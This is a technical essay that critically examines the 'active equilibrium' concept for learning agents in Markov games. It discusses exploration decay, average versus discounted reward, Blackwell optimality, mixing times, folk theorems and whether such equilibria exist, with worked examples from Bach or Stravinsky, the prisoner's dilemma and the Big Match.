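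A learning rule can also be designed to guarantee reachability. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026), each player holds beliefs about the others' policies, restricted to a finite grid. Players respond to their beliefs, test them against what they observe, and replace rejected beliefs with randomly drawn ones. They occasionally replace beliefs that pass the test too. Every belief on the grid has a positive chance of being drawn, so the players can reach any combination of beliefs.

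The drawback is that the search is largely random, and the grid grows quickly. For two players with two actions, four states and probabilities in steps of a tenth, each player has 11⁴ = 14,641 possible beliefs, and the pair has about 214 million combinations.

The theorem fits neural-network policies less well because it assumes a finite chain and their parameters are real numbers. Results for continuous learners need additional proof. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) proves that, for one family of learners with small step sizes and sufficiently small observation noise, the long-run distribution approaches that of a finite chain as random mutations become rare. Because computers store parameters to finite precision, a neural network technically has finitely many policies, but far too many for a learner to visit them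 all.

### How fast the noise may fade

The theorem that Kim and colleagues borrow keeps ε fixed while play runs forever, and only then considers smaller values of ε. In their own definition, ε shrinks during play. The two can give different answers. In the example with X and Y, suppose the agents start at X in round 2 and the noise in round t is 1/t². The probability that they never leave X is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2.

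When the chance of leaving X in round t is 1/t², the agents stay there forever half the time, so the starting point can still decide the outcome. With noise of 1/t, they are certain to leave X if a single mistake is enough, but if leaving takes two simultaneous mistakes, the chance of escape in round t is again 1/t². In a one-state game, noise of 1/t is enough for each agent to try every action infinitely often, so the GLIE condition alone does not guarantee that the outcome is independent of where the agents start.

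Benaïm, Bravo and Faure (2026), in *On the occupation measure of evolution models with vanishing mutations*, give a sufficient condition for the noise to shrink slowly enough. If the noise shrinks like t^(−A), the share of time spent in each position converges to the unique limit whenever 2A times the "energy barrier" is less than 1. The energy barrier is roughly the number of mistakes needed to escape the worst trap. It is 1 in the original example, so any A below 1/2 works. If leaving X takes two mistakes and returning takes three, the barrier is 2, so the condition requires A below 1/4. The condition is not necessary, since noise of 1/t also works in the original example. Robles (1998), in *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, found that in models of large populations, the conditions for forgetting the start become more restrictive as the population grows.

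Kim and colleagues do not specify how fast exploration should decay. They say that multi-agent algorithms generally explore persistently and so satisfy GLIE (greedy in the limit with infinite exploration), but an agent that explores at a constant rate, like the Q-learner in their Bach or Stravinsky experiment, never becomes greedy. Constant exploration noise can still make the agents' long-run behavior independent of where they started, but that behavior settles into the distribution for that level of noise, not the limiting distribution as noise vanishes.

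Reducing exploration slowly also slows convergence. With ε at 0.01, the agents take about a million rounds to escape a trap that requires three simultaneous mistakes to leave. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that two Q-learners with vanishing exploration spend almost all their time at the Nash equilibrium in the long run, and attributes the collusion seen in simulations to insufficient learning.

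## Average reward against discounted reward

To choose between the places where joint learning might end, agent i needs a score for each one. Kim and colleagues use the average reward per step over an infinite run:

ρ_i = lim (T→∞) (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}].

Here r_t is agent i's reward at step t, and the expectation E is over the randomness in the agents' actions, the game and everyone's updates. If play settles into the long-run distribution μ̄, then ρ_i equals i's expected reward under μ̄. Agent i looks for the policy and update function that maximize ρ_i.

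The rewards in a finite stretch of play have no effect on ρ_i. If every reward lies between 0 and 2, changing the first N of them changes the average over T steps by at most 2N/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows.

The average therefore can't tell i whether it is better to be one round away from Bach or a hundred. The differential value can, because it adds up how far each later reward lies above or below the average:

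v_i = E[(r₀ − ρ_i) + (r₁ − ρ_i) + …].

If i is holding out for Bach and j will switch after N more rounds, ρ_i is 2. Each round of waiting falls short of that by 2 and every later round matches it, so v_i = −2N. (Cycles need more care. If the agents alternate between the two concerts, i receives 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, and the running total flips between 1/2 and 0 for ever. The usual remedy is to average the running totals, which gives 1/4.)

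### How long a discounting agent will wait

The discounted objective is E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. Its weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. This is only a rough guide to how far ahead rewards matter. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, but about 35% of the weight falls after the tenth step.

Suppose i and j have settled on Stravinsky, which pays i 1 per round. If i holds out for Bach, it gets zero for N rounds and then 2 per round for ever. Holding out is worth 2γ^N/(1 − γ) and staying is worth 1/(1 − γ), so a discounting agent holds out only if

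γ^N > 1/2.

A discounting agent will wait at most 6 rounds at γ = 0.9, 68 at γ = 0.99 and 692 at γ = 0.999, or roughly 0.69 times the effective horizon. An agent that maximises average reward compares only the long-run averages, 2 and 1, so it will wait any finite number of rounds N for the higher one.

Agent i will rarely know N in advance. Suppose that j switches with probability q after each round in which i plays Bach, as in the copying example above. A discounting agent holds out if q is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, which allows an average wait of up to 9 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. It accepts a longer average wait when the length is random than when it is fixed, because a switch that comes earlier than average increases its discounted reward by more than an equally late one reduces it. When q is 0.0001, γ has to exceed about 0.9999.

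### Is the limit more than a long horizon?

A higher γ also makes an agent wait longer, and in a finite problem with one decision-maker, using average reward is nearly the same as discounting with γ very close to 1. Agent i faces such a problem if the other agents have fixed update rules and finitely many possible policies, because i can treat those policies as part of the state.

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy, now called Blackwell-optimal, also earns the highest possible average reward. Blackwell's abstract, reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica, presents the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one.

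Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) set out the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The discounted value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ. It is enough to compare the policies that always take the same action in a given state, and there are finitely many of these. Their ranking therefore stops changing once γ passes some value below 1, and the best policy stays the best from there on. Since (1 − γ) times a policy's discounted value approaches its average reward as γ approaches 1, this best policy also has the highest average reward.

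In the waiting problem, the decision last changes at γ = 2^(−1/N), which is about 0.933 for a wait of 10 rounds and 0.993 for a wait of 100. For any one N, a long enough horizon leads to the same decision as the average reward. But no single γ gives the right decision for every finite N, as the average reward does.

Raising γ a little at a time can also mislead. One of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples includes a choice between a reward of 1 now and a sequence of rewards 0, 6 and −8. The sequence is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, so the agent switches to the sequence as γ passes 1/4 and switches back as γ passes 1/2. They prove that the best choice can alternate any number of times before it settles.

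The threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, report that in some problems with random transitions, the horizon needed for Blackwell optimality grows like 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. That is about a million steps for 60 states, and in an active Markov game n counts every combination of game state and other agents' policies. If the agent only wants the highest average reward, nothing in the problem is random, and all rewards are whole numbers, a horizon of 8Wn³ is enough, where W is the size of the largest reward. This bound grows much more slowly with n. The waiting problem needs a horizon of only about 1.44N.

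*Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, shows with a small example that Blackwell's theorem can fail when the decision-maker can't see the state. The decision-maker starts in a bad state and has two actions. "Try" gives no reward but has a 1/2 chance of moving it to a good state for ever. "Collect" gives a reward of 1 in the good state and nothing otherwise. The decision-maker sees neither the state nor its rewards, so it has to decide how many times to try before it starts collecting. The best number is 3 at γ = 0.9, 6 at γ = 0.99 and 9 at γ = 0.999, and it keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for every γ near 1. To reach the highest possible average reward, which is 1, the decision-maker has to go on trying for ever at longer and longer intervals, which no discounting agent would do.

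In this example, the limit differs in kind from a long horizon. Agents that learn together are often in a similar position, because they can't observe each other's parameters. The practical loss may be small, though, because Rosenberg and colleagues also prove that in any finite problem with hidden states, for any margin of error, a single policy comes within that margin of the optimum for every γ close enough to 1.

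### Learning without a discount factor

The practical argument for average reward is that i doesn't have to choose γ before it knows how slowly j learns. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) studies a planner that estimates a one-agent problem from n samples of each action in each state. It proves that discounted planning can find a policy with nearly the highest average reward, using as few samples, up to a constant factor, as any method that fixes its sampling in advance. But the horizon has to be about √(nH), ignoring a logarithmic term, where H is a bound on the gap between the best and worst differential values under optimal play. In the waiting problem, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, that gap is N, so choosing γ well requires a rough idea of how long the wait will be.

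Planning directly for the average reward doesn't require H. Its guarantee depends instead on the problem's diameter, the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. The diameter is at least as large as the gap in differential values and can be much larger.

A discount factor close to 1 also means the agent must work with large numbers that barely differ. At γ = 0.999, being settled at Bach is worth 2,000 and being one round away from it is worth 1,998. The corresponding differential values are 0 and −2. Zurek and Chen show that the number of samples needed for a given absolute error grows as 1/(1 − γ)³, a thousandfold increase from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99. Much of this increase occurs because the values are larger, and for a given percentage error it is only tenfold. Kim and colleagues report that LILI's learning became unstable as γ approached 1.

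Discounting also has the advantage that each full update of the estimates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, which pulls the estimates towards a single answer. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that average-reward updates lack this property however one measures the error, and that the theory of average-reward learning is less developed as a result. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) proves that an average-reward form of Q-learning converges in finite problems that are weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for any states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does.

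That proof assumes an environment with fixed rules. *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2026) analyses many agents, but each one acts in its own environment and can't affect what the others experience. Neither result covers two learners that keep changing each other's behaviour.

Average reward can also jump when a policy changes only slightly, and Grand-Clément and Petrik note that this can make gradient methods inefficient. Suppose i is at Stravinsky and in each round starts to hold out with probability ε and, once it has started, never goes back. Its average reward is 2 for every ε above zero and 1 when ε is zero.

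### Indifference to the transition

If ε were one in a million in the same example, agent i would spend an average of a million rounds at Stravinsky before it began to hold out, and its average reward would still be 2. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their objective gives the same value to all update functions that lead to the same optimal ending, however slowly.

Bias optimality is the standard refinement of the average-reward criterion. Among the policies with the highest average reward, a bias-optimal policy has the highest differential value from every starting position. If one way of teaching j takes 20 rounds and another takes 20,000, both lead to an average reward of 2, but their differential values are −40 and −40,000. Kim and colleagues say that their practical algorithm, which learns differential values, also favours endings that can be reached with less lost reward.

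Some ties remain even then. Earning 1 now and 0 in every later round gives the same average and total reward as earning 1 in the next round and 0 in all others. The discounted values are 1 and γ, so only the first is Blackwell-optimal. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes average, bias and Blackwell optimality as successively stricter criteria.

A bias-optimal agent still accepts any finite loss for a higher average reward. Suppose that holding out lowered agent i's reward by a million units per round for a thousand rounds, then raised its reward in every later round from 1 to 1.001. The agent would hold out, although it would need a trillion rounds to recover the loss. Bias optimality only makes the agent choose, among the policies with the highest average reward, one that loses the least along the way.

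Average reward also gives i no reason to stop trying at any particular time. If j might never adapt, i should eventually go back to Stravinsky, but waiting a finite time longer never lowers i's average reward. Discounting does give i a reason to stop at a particular time, but the stopping time depends on γ.

### Losses that are permanent

A finite stretch of play can still matter through its lasting effects on the other agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, i can lead the greedy Q-learner whose estimate for cooperating starts at −15 into lasting cooperation.

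Suppose that i instead defects whenever j cooperates. With a learning rate of 0.5, j's estimate for cooperating falls to −15.75 after the first such round and to about −16.5 after the second. After eight such rounds it is below −20, the lowest value j's estimate for defecting can reach, so j will never cooperate again. Agent i gains 1 in each of those eight rounds and loses 1 in every round afterwards.

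An average-reward agent that knew j's learning rule would avoid this trap, but one that is still learning might discover it only by falling in. The weakly communicating condition in Yu and colleagues' theorem excludes such traps. If j keeps exploring, the loss is no longer permanent, but it may last a long time.

### Mixing times

Even when holding out is the right choice, its advantage takes time to appear. Over the first T rounds, holding out earns an average of 2(T − N)/T, which is above 1 only when T is more than 2N. The average comes within 10% of its limit of 2 at T = 10N. An agent that judges policies by runs shorter than 2N rounds will therefore prefer Stravinsky, even if its stated objective is the infinite average.

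This kind of delay is called the mixing time, the number of steps until the distribution of states is close to its long-run distribution, wherever play began. By convention, "close" means that no event's probability is off by more than 1/4. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) also uses a version based on rewards, which counts the steps until the average reward so far stays within a chosen error of its limit. In the waiting problem, this takes 10N steps for a 10% error.

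Riemer and colleagues consider families of problems that grow by adding regions or by making existing regions larger. They prove that the mixing time in such a family grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states. An agent needs about one mixing time of play to get an unbiased estimate of a policy's average reward, so in large problems it can make very few unbiased updates. In practice it updates sooner and favours whatever has earned high reward recently. Riemer and colleagues prefer average reward to discounting because discounting is short-sighted, but their theorem shows how an agent that updates its average-reward estimates too soon can be short-sighted in the same way.

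The effect appeared in a grid of 1,000 cells where the goal changed at regular intervals. After 10,000 steps of training, agents facing many goals and long gaps between changes did little better than random movement. In another experiment, which switched trained policies between Atari games, the mixing time grew in proportion to both the number of games and the time spent on each. For a common research set-up with six games and 50 million steps on each, these results imply a mixing time of about 5 billion steps for a 10% error and 15 billion for a 5% error.

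*Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) likewise attributes average-reward learning's heavy data needs to its longer effective horizon, and proposes pooling several learners' experience. Pooling helps when many learners face the same problem, but an agent trying to influence one particular opponent may have no one to pool with.

Riemer and colleagues' theory assumes that every policy leads to a single long-run distribution with no cycles. In an active Markov game, noise in the agents' updates can produce such a distribution. But if the agents need a million rounds to escape a trap, an average over far fewer rounds mostly reflects where they started.

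## Active equilibrium

As long as the other agents' update functions stay fixed, an agent that maximises its average reward faces a one-agent problem. If every agent chooses its policy and update function this way, each one's best choice depends on everyone else's. Kim and colleagues define an active equilibrium as a set of starting policies θ* and update functions U* from which no agent can gain by changing its own:

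ρ_i(s, θ_i*, θ_−i*, U_i*, U_−i*) ≥ ρ_i(s, θ_i, θ_−i*, U_i, U_−i*).

The inequality must hold for every agent i, every starting state s, and every policy θ_i and update function U_i that i could use. The left side is i's average reward when everyone keeps to the equilibrium. The right side is i's average reward if it starts from another policy, uses another update function, or both. The other agents keep their starting policies and update functions, but their later policies may differ because their updates depend on what i does. In a Nash equilibrium, the other agents' policies are instead held fixed when i deviates.

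In the earlier Bach or Stravinsky example, agent j sometimes copies i's last action. If i always plays B, i averages 2, the highest reward in the table, and j averages 1, the most it can get from an agent that always plays B, so this is an active equilibrium. If i always plays S instead, i averages 1. This is not an active equilibrium, because i could switch permanently to B and j would follow, but it would be one if j never changed its policy.

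Two naive gradient learners are never in an active equilibrium in this game. Their rewards add up to at most 3 per round, so at least one of them averages 3/2 or less. That agent could average 2 by holding out for its favourite concert.

The inequality has to hold at every starting state but only at the starting policies θ*, so whether a pair of agents is in active equilibrium can depend on whether their memory is part of the state or the policies. Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. If they start by cooperating, they cooperate forever and average −1. If one of them has just defected, they take turns defecting and average −1.5, and either could raise its average to −1 by always cooperating. The pair is therefore not in active equilibrium when the state includes the last joint action, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The same behaviour does satisfy the definition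 if the update functions copy the other agent's last move and both agents' starting policies are to cooperate.

### Nash, correlated and cyclic equilibria

A stationary Nash equilibrium is an active equilibrium in which no agent updates its policy. When the others' policies never change, agent i faces a fixed environment, and if that environment is finite, some fixed policy does as well as any changing policy. So policies that form a Nash equilibrium for average reward also form an active equilibrium if every update function leaves them unchanged.

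In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action at random and tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. In Bach or Stravinsky, the referee could toss a fair coin to choose the concert, which gives each agent an average payoff of 3/2. Kim and colleagues count this as an active equilibrium with k = 1 and correlated actions. Separate agents can correlate their actions only if they share a signal, which has to be added to the model.

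A cyclic equilibrium is a fixed list of policies that the agents play in order, repeatedly, where no agent can gain by deviating at any point. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman introduced the idea in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* with a two-state game. Player 1 decides in one state and player 2 in the other, and each can keep the game where it is or send it to the other player. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send, but then player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep, but then player 1 prefers to send. So the only stationary equilibrium is random, with player 1 sending with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly recalculates the value of each state, never settles on this equilibrium. In games of this type, it ends in a cycle of policies that is a cyclic equilibrium. In tests on random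 games with simultaneous moves, one version of value iteration found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

*Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) describes a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic. This is a good reason for a definition to allow k greater than 1.

However, Zinkevich and colleagues define their equilibria for discounted rewards, and a discounted equilibrium need not be an active one. For example, if i would have to hold out for ten rounds before j switched to Bach, staying at Stravinsky would be i's best choice at γ = 0.9 but not for average reward. The special cases therefore require restating the older definitions in terms of average reward.

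### Policies that change over time

A non-stationary Nash equilibrium is a sequence of policies, one for each round, such that no agent gains by replacing its own sequence. Kim and colleagues say that such equilibria are generally intractable because the sequence is infinite and unconstrained. They call active equilibrium more practical because the update functions constrain how policies can change.

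The search is still large under the constraint. Suppose an agent's policy is its probability of playing B, in steps of 0.1, which gives 11 policies. A deterministic update function assigns a next policy to each combination of the 11 current policies and 4 joint actions, so there are 11⁴⁴ such functions, or about 7 × 10⁴⁵. In their follow-up paper, Kim and colleagues accept that having to search over learning processes as well as policies is a drawback of the definition.

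The work they cite on non-stationary equilibria also partly supports the opposite view, that letting policies vary with time can make an equilibrium easier to find, at least when the agents may correlate their actions. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that computing stationary equilibria in two-player discounted games is PPAD-hard, even for a weak form of correlated equilibrium. (An efficient method for a PPAD-hard problem would also solve a large class of problems that most researchers believe to be intractable.) The paper also gives an algorithm for finding non-stationary equilibria of that weak form, which runs in time polynomial in all the parameters according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). Neither result covers active equilibria.

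In game theory, the closest match to an agent with parameters θ and update function U is a strategy with memory. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) studies players that choose actions based on a memory state and update that state after each round, possibly at random. The agent does the same, with θ as its memory. An active equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game, played between such strategies. U does not have to be learning in the ordinary sense, so tit-for-tat qualifies even though it only copies the other player's last move.

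### Equilibria between learning algorithms

The idea that learning rules should be in equilibrium is older. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) objected that researchers usually asked whether learning leads to an equilibrium, but not whether anyone would want to use the learning rule. They treated the choice of algorithm as a move in a game between the agents' designers. Two algorithms are in a learning equilibrium if neither player can raise its long-run average reward by switching to another algorithm, whatever the payoff table is.

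This requirement is much stronger than active equilibrium, which concerns a single game. The players begin without knowing the payoffs, and the same pair of algorithms must be in equilibrium for every payoff table in a class. An efficient learning equilibrium adds two conditions on speed. The players must get close to the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium, and a deviation must stop being profitable, within a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of actions and the desired accuracy. Active equilibrium has no such conditions, because a finite delay does not affect the long-run average reward.

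Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that efficient learning equilibria exist for repeated games in which both players see each other's actions and payoffs. In their construction, the players first try every joint action in a fixed order to learn the payoff table. They then compute a Nash equilibrium by a shared rule and play it. If one player deviates at any point, the other tries to minimise the deviator's payoff for the rest of the game. The other player can do this before knowing the whole table, by assuming that each untried joint action gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff and correcting that assumption after seeing the result.

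If players can't see each other's payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. Consider two games with the same payoffs for player 1:

| Game 1 | first | second |
|---|---|---|
| first | 6, 0 | 0, 100 |
| second | 5, -100 | 1, 500 |

| Game 2 | first | second |
|---|---|---|
| first | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| second | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The only equilibrium of game 1 is for both players to play their second action, and the only equilibrium of game 2 is for both to play their first. But in game 2, player 2 can behave as it would in game 1. Player 1 can't tell the two games apart, so both end up playing their second action and player 2 gets 10 instead of 9.

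*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) proves a related result about completely uncoupled rules, which use only a player's own actions and payoffs. No such rule can both lead to the outcomes with the highest total payoff and leave no player with a reason to deviate. The proof similarly has one player follow the rule but feed it altered payoffs. Active equilibrium avoids these problems by letting each agent choose its best response to the others' actual update functions, which a real agent would have to infer.

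Tennenholtz (2012), in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, also required the algorithms to remain in equilibrium after players have failed to follow them for some finite time. The two tit-for-tat agents stuck taking turns to defect show why this requirement is useful.

### Farsighted stability

Economists use "farsighted" for a different idea. In *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, Chwe considered players who act in public, alone or in groups, and who expect that any move may provoke further moves. Players care only about the final outcome. A move is deterred if it might lead to a stable outcome that the players who made it don't prefer to the one they left, and an outcome is stable if every move away from it is deterred. Whether one outcome is stable depends on which others are, so Chwe takes the largest set of outcomes consistent with this rule, called the largest consistent set.

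*Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Suzuki and Muto, 2000) analyzes the largest consistent set for that game. Mutual cooperation is stable because a player that defects can expect the other to defect too, which leaves both at mutual defection. Mutual defection is stable because a player that cooperates alone only makes itself worse off. If the two players can also change their strategies together, only mutual cooperation is stable. When players can use mixed strategies, however, the largest consistent set contains every pair of strategies that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, whether or not the players can move together.

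Like average reward, farsighted stability does not depend on the steps leading to the final outcome, but it involves no learning rules. A player in Chwe's theory responds whenever doing so would eventually benefit it, while an agent in an active Markov game responds according to its update function, even if that leaves it worse off. Active equilibrium also allows only one agent at a time to deviate, so two agents that both defect and never update remain in equilibrium even though both would gain by changing together.

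### Three games offered in its favour

In the follow-up paper, Kim and colleagues compare active and Nash equilibria in three games and conclude that active equilibrium is the desired solution for multi-agent learning, but none of the comparisons is quite fair to Nash equilibrium.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma repeated a finite number of times. Its only Nash outcome is defection in every round. Both players defect in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't win cooperation in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kim and colleagues say that tit-for-tat, written into the update functions, is nevertheless an active equilibrium that sustains cooperation.

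This depends on whether agents can count rounds. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat agents get −10 each. An agent that instead cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets −9, and the other cannot retaliate. The definition allows θ to include a round counter, and if it does, this deviation is available and cooperation unravels as before. If an agent's next action can depend only on the last joint action, it cannot recognize the tenth round. A rule that defects after mutual cooperation will then defect in round two, for a total of −17 if it keeps defecting or −13 if it alternates. So tit-for-tat remains an active equilibrium in this case, but it would also be a Nash equilibrium between players with the same limitation.

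A finite game also has no long-run average, so the definition doesn't strictly apply to it. Kim and colleagues chose the finite version because the infinite one has infinitely many Nash equilibria, which they say makes comparison impossible. Those equilibria include mutual tit-for-tat.

Their second example is the cycle in Bach or Stravinsky that pays each agent 3/2. They compare it only with repeating one of the three Nash equilibria of a single round. But alternating is already a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game once strategies may depend on the round or on past play. If j will go to Bach in odd rounds and Stravinsky in even ones whatever happens, i loses by going anywhere else. Any other schedule works equally well, so ten rounds have 1,024 equilibria of this kind. (The printed update function omits one of the four joint actions, but the alternation is an equilibrium however the gap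 is filled.)

In the third game, the payoffs change every round. If both agents play A, each gets 2 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds. The payoffs are reversed if both play B, and agents that choose differently get nothing. Kim and colleagues report an average of 2/3 for the Nash equilibria in which both always play A or both always play B, but the correct average is (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2. The active equilibrium, in which both agents switch actions every round, gives 2, so it is still better, but by much less than the reported figure implies. If the state includes the current payoff table, so that policies can depend on it, switching is also a stationary Nash equilibrium.

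The same example contains a worse active equilibrium. Under the printed rule, each agent switches its action after every round, whatever the other does. If both start with B instead of A, they get 1 in every round, less than the 3/2 from never switching. Agent i can't change when j switches, and it gets nothing whenever it doesn't match j, so it can't do better alone.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) gives a more persuasive kind of example. It describes versions of Jordan's game in which the replicator dynamic, a standard model where better-performing actions gradually become more common, settles into a six-step cycle. Payoffs on this cycle can be much better than at the equilibrium. But the cycle is not necessarily an active equilibrium, because a player might gain by learning differently.

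### Better than Nash, and for whom

Kim and colleagues also claim that, in general, the lower bound on the performance of active equilibria is the upper bound for other solution concepts. Read literally, this means that the worst active equilibrium is at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium. That can't be right, because every stationary Nash equilibrium for average reward is an active equilibrium. For example, two agents that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma and never update are in an active equilibrium, and they get −2 each.

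Because every Nash equilibrium of this kind is also an active equilibrium, the best active equilibrium is at least as good as the best of these Nash equilibria, and the worst is at least as bad as the worst of them, under any single measure used to rank them. In the game with changing payoffs, the agents can do worse by switching out of step than by never switching.

The folk theorem shows that the set can include all achievable payoffs that give each agent at least its minmax value (what it can still get when the others try to minimise its payoff). The agents follow a schedule of joint actions whose average payoffs are the chosen ones, and if one agent deviates, the others punish it for ever. The deviator may gain for a round or two, but this finite gain does not affect its long-run average payoff, which falls to its minmax value or below. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror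 Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) distinguishes this version of the theorem from a stricter one for discounted rewards, in which agents must be sufficiently patient and the threats must be credible.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the minmax value is −2, which an agent can always secure by defecting. Suppose j cooperates in every round while i alternates between cooperating and defecting. Agent i then averages −0.5 (from −1 and 0) and j averages −2 (from −1 and −3). If i's update function switches to permanent defection as soon as j defects, j can't improve on −2, so it has no reason to deviate. If j's update function similarly punishes any extra defection by i, this lopsided arrangement is an active equilibrium. So are mutual cooperation, the same arrangement with the roles reversed, and many schedules in between.

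Predicting that agents will reach an active equilibrium therefore rules out very little. The same paper on mirror descent makes this point about folk theorems in general, which describe the payoffs that agents can sustain but don't select among them. Adding update functions to the definition also gives the agents something further to coordinate on. In Bach or Stravinsky, let each agent choose between holding out for its favourite concert and learning naively, and suppose that two learners are equally likely to end up at either concert:

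| Choice of rule | j holds out | j learns |
|---|---|---|
| i holds out | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| i learns | 1, 2 | 3/2, 3/2 |

There are two equilibria without randomness, and in each, one agent holds out while the other learns. The agents disagree about which equilibrium is better, just as they disagreed about the concerts, so selecting an equilibrium is no easier with learning rules than it was with actions.

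### Whether one always exists

Kim and colleagues do not prove that every active Markov game has an active equilibrium. Their uniqueness theorem concerns the long-run distribution produced by given update functions, and it does not establish whether any update functions satisfy the inequality.

In a repeated game with one state, an active equilibrium exists if agents can use mixed policies, since they can play a Nash equilibrium of the single round and never update. It may not exist if their choices are more limited. In matching pennies, for example, there is no equilibrium if each agent's policy is either heads or tails and updates must be deterministic. Agent i knows j's starting policy and update function and sees every joint action, so it can work out j's next move and win every round. Agent j could do the same to i, so an equilibrium would have to give both of them an average payoff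 of 1, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. If updates can be random, an equilibrium does exist, because each agent can redraw its policy with a coin toss after every round.

Games with several states are harder. Brafman and Tennenholtz noted in 2004 that there were no general results on the existence of Nash equilibria in average-reward stochastic games. When they extended their work to such games, they considered only the version in which players maximise their total reward and compensate each other with side payments.

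The standard example of the difficulty is the Big Match. In each round, j chooses 0 or 1 and i tries to predict the choice, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If i ever predicts 1, it receives that round's score in every later round, whatever either agent does afterward.

Agent j has a simple optimal strategy, which is to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability in each round and so hold i to 1/2 (*General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, 2014). Agent i has no strategy this simple. Suppose it predicts 1 with the same probability x in every round. If x is above zero and j always chooses 0, then i will eventually predict 1, be wrong, and get nothing from then on. If x is zero, j can always choose 1, and i is wrong every time. Making x depend on the round number doesn't help either, because j can choose 0 until i has almost no chance left of ever predicting 1, and then choose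 1 in every later round.

With discounting, i has an optimal stationary strategy. Predicting 1 with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) guarantees a discounted average of 1/2. This probability is about 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. It approaches zero as γ approaches 1, and at zero i no longer has the guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) proves that limits of discounted equilibria are average-reward equilibria, but its proof requires discounted values to approach average rewards uniformly across policies, which doesn't happen in the Big Match.

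Agent i has to remember what j has done to do well. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) presents a strategy that goes back to Blackwell and Ferguson (1968). Let m be the number of times j has chosen 0 minus the number of times it has chosen 1, and let M be a fixed whole number. Agent i predicts 1 with probability 1/(m + M + 1)². If j keeps choosing 1, m falls to −M, and i then predicts 1 with certainty and is right. If j keeps choosing 0, m rises, and the chance that i ever predicts 1 is less than 1/M. A large M guarantees i a payoff of nearly 1/2 against any opponent.

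No strategy guarantees i exactly 1/2. If a strategy might predict 1 after some sequence of choices by j, let p be the probability that it does so at the first such point. Agent j can follow that sequence, choose 0 at that point and toss a coin from then on, which leaves i with at most (1 − p)/2. A strategy that guaranteed 1/2 could therefore never predict 1, but then j could hold i to zero. In an exact equilibrium, i would have to get at least 1/2, and j would have to be unable to reduce i's payoff. So if the agents' policies and update functions allow all of these strategies, the Big Match has no active equilibrium, only approximate ones.

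The count m can grow without limit, so i needs infinitely many policies to store it in θ. Hansen and colleagues prove that near-optimal play is possible with a number of memory states that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They also prove that if i has finitely many memory states and j can see which one it is in, i cannot guarantee more than zero. This second result applies to an agent with finitely many policies and a deterministic update function, because an opponent that knows the function can work out the agent's current policy from the play so far.

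Kim and colleagues assume that the game's states communicate, which would exclude the Big Match because no agent can leave an absorbing state once the game reaches it. But a learning opponent can create an equally irreversible situation even when the underlying game has only one state, as when a greedy Q-learner permanently stops cooperating.

### When only one agent is farsighted

According to Kim and colleagues, agents reach an active equilibrium if they all maximise their average reward. This is true if each agent is already making its best choice given the others' choices, but it does not follow that agents searching separately will reach one. Two agents that each keep choosing their own preferred concert, expecting the other to adapt, will average zero reward and are not in equilibrium.

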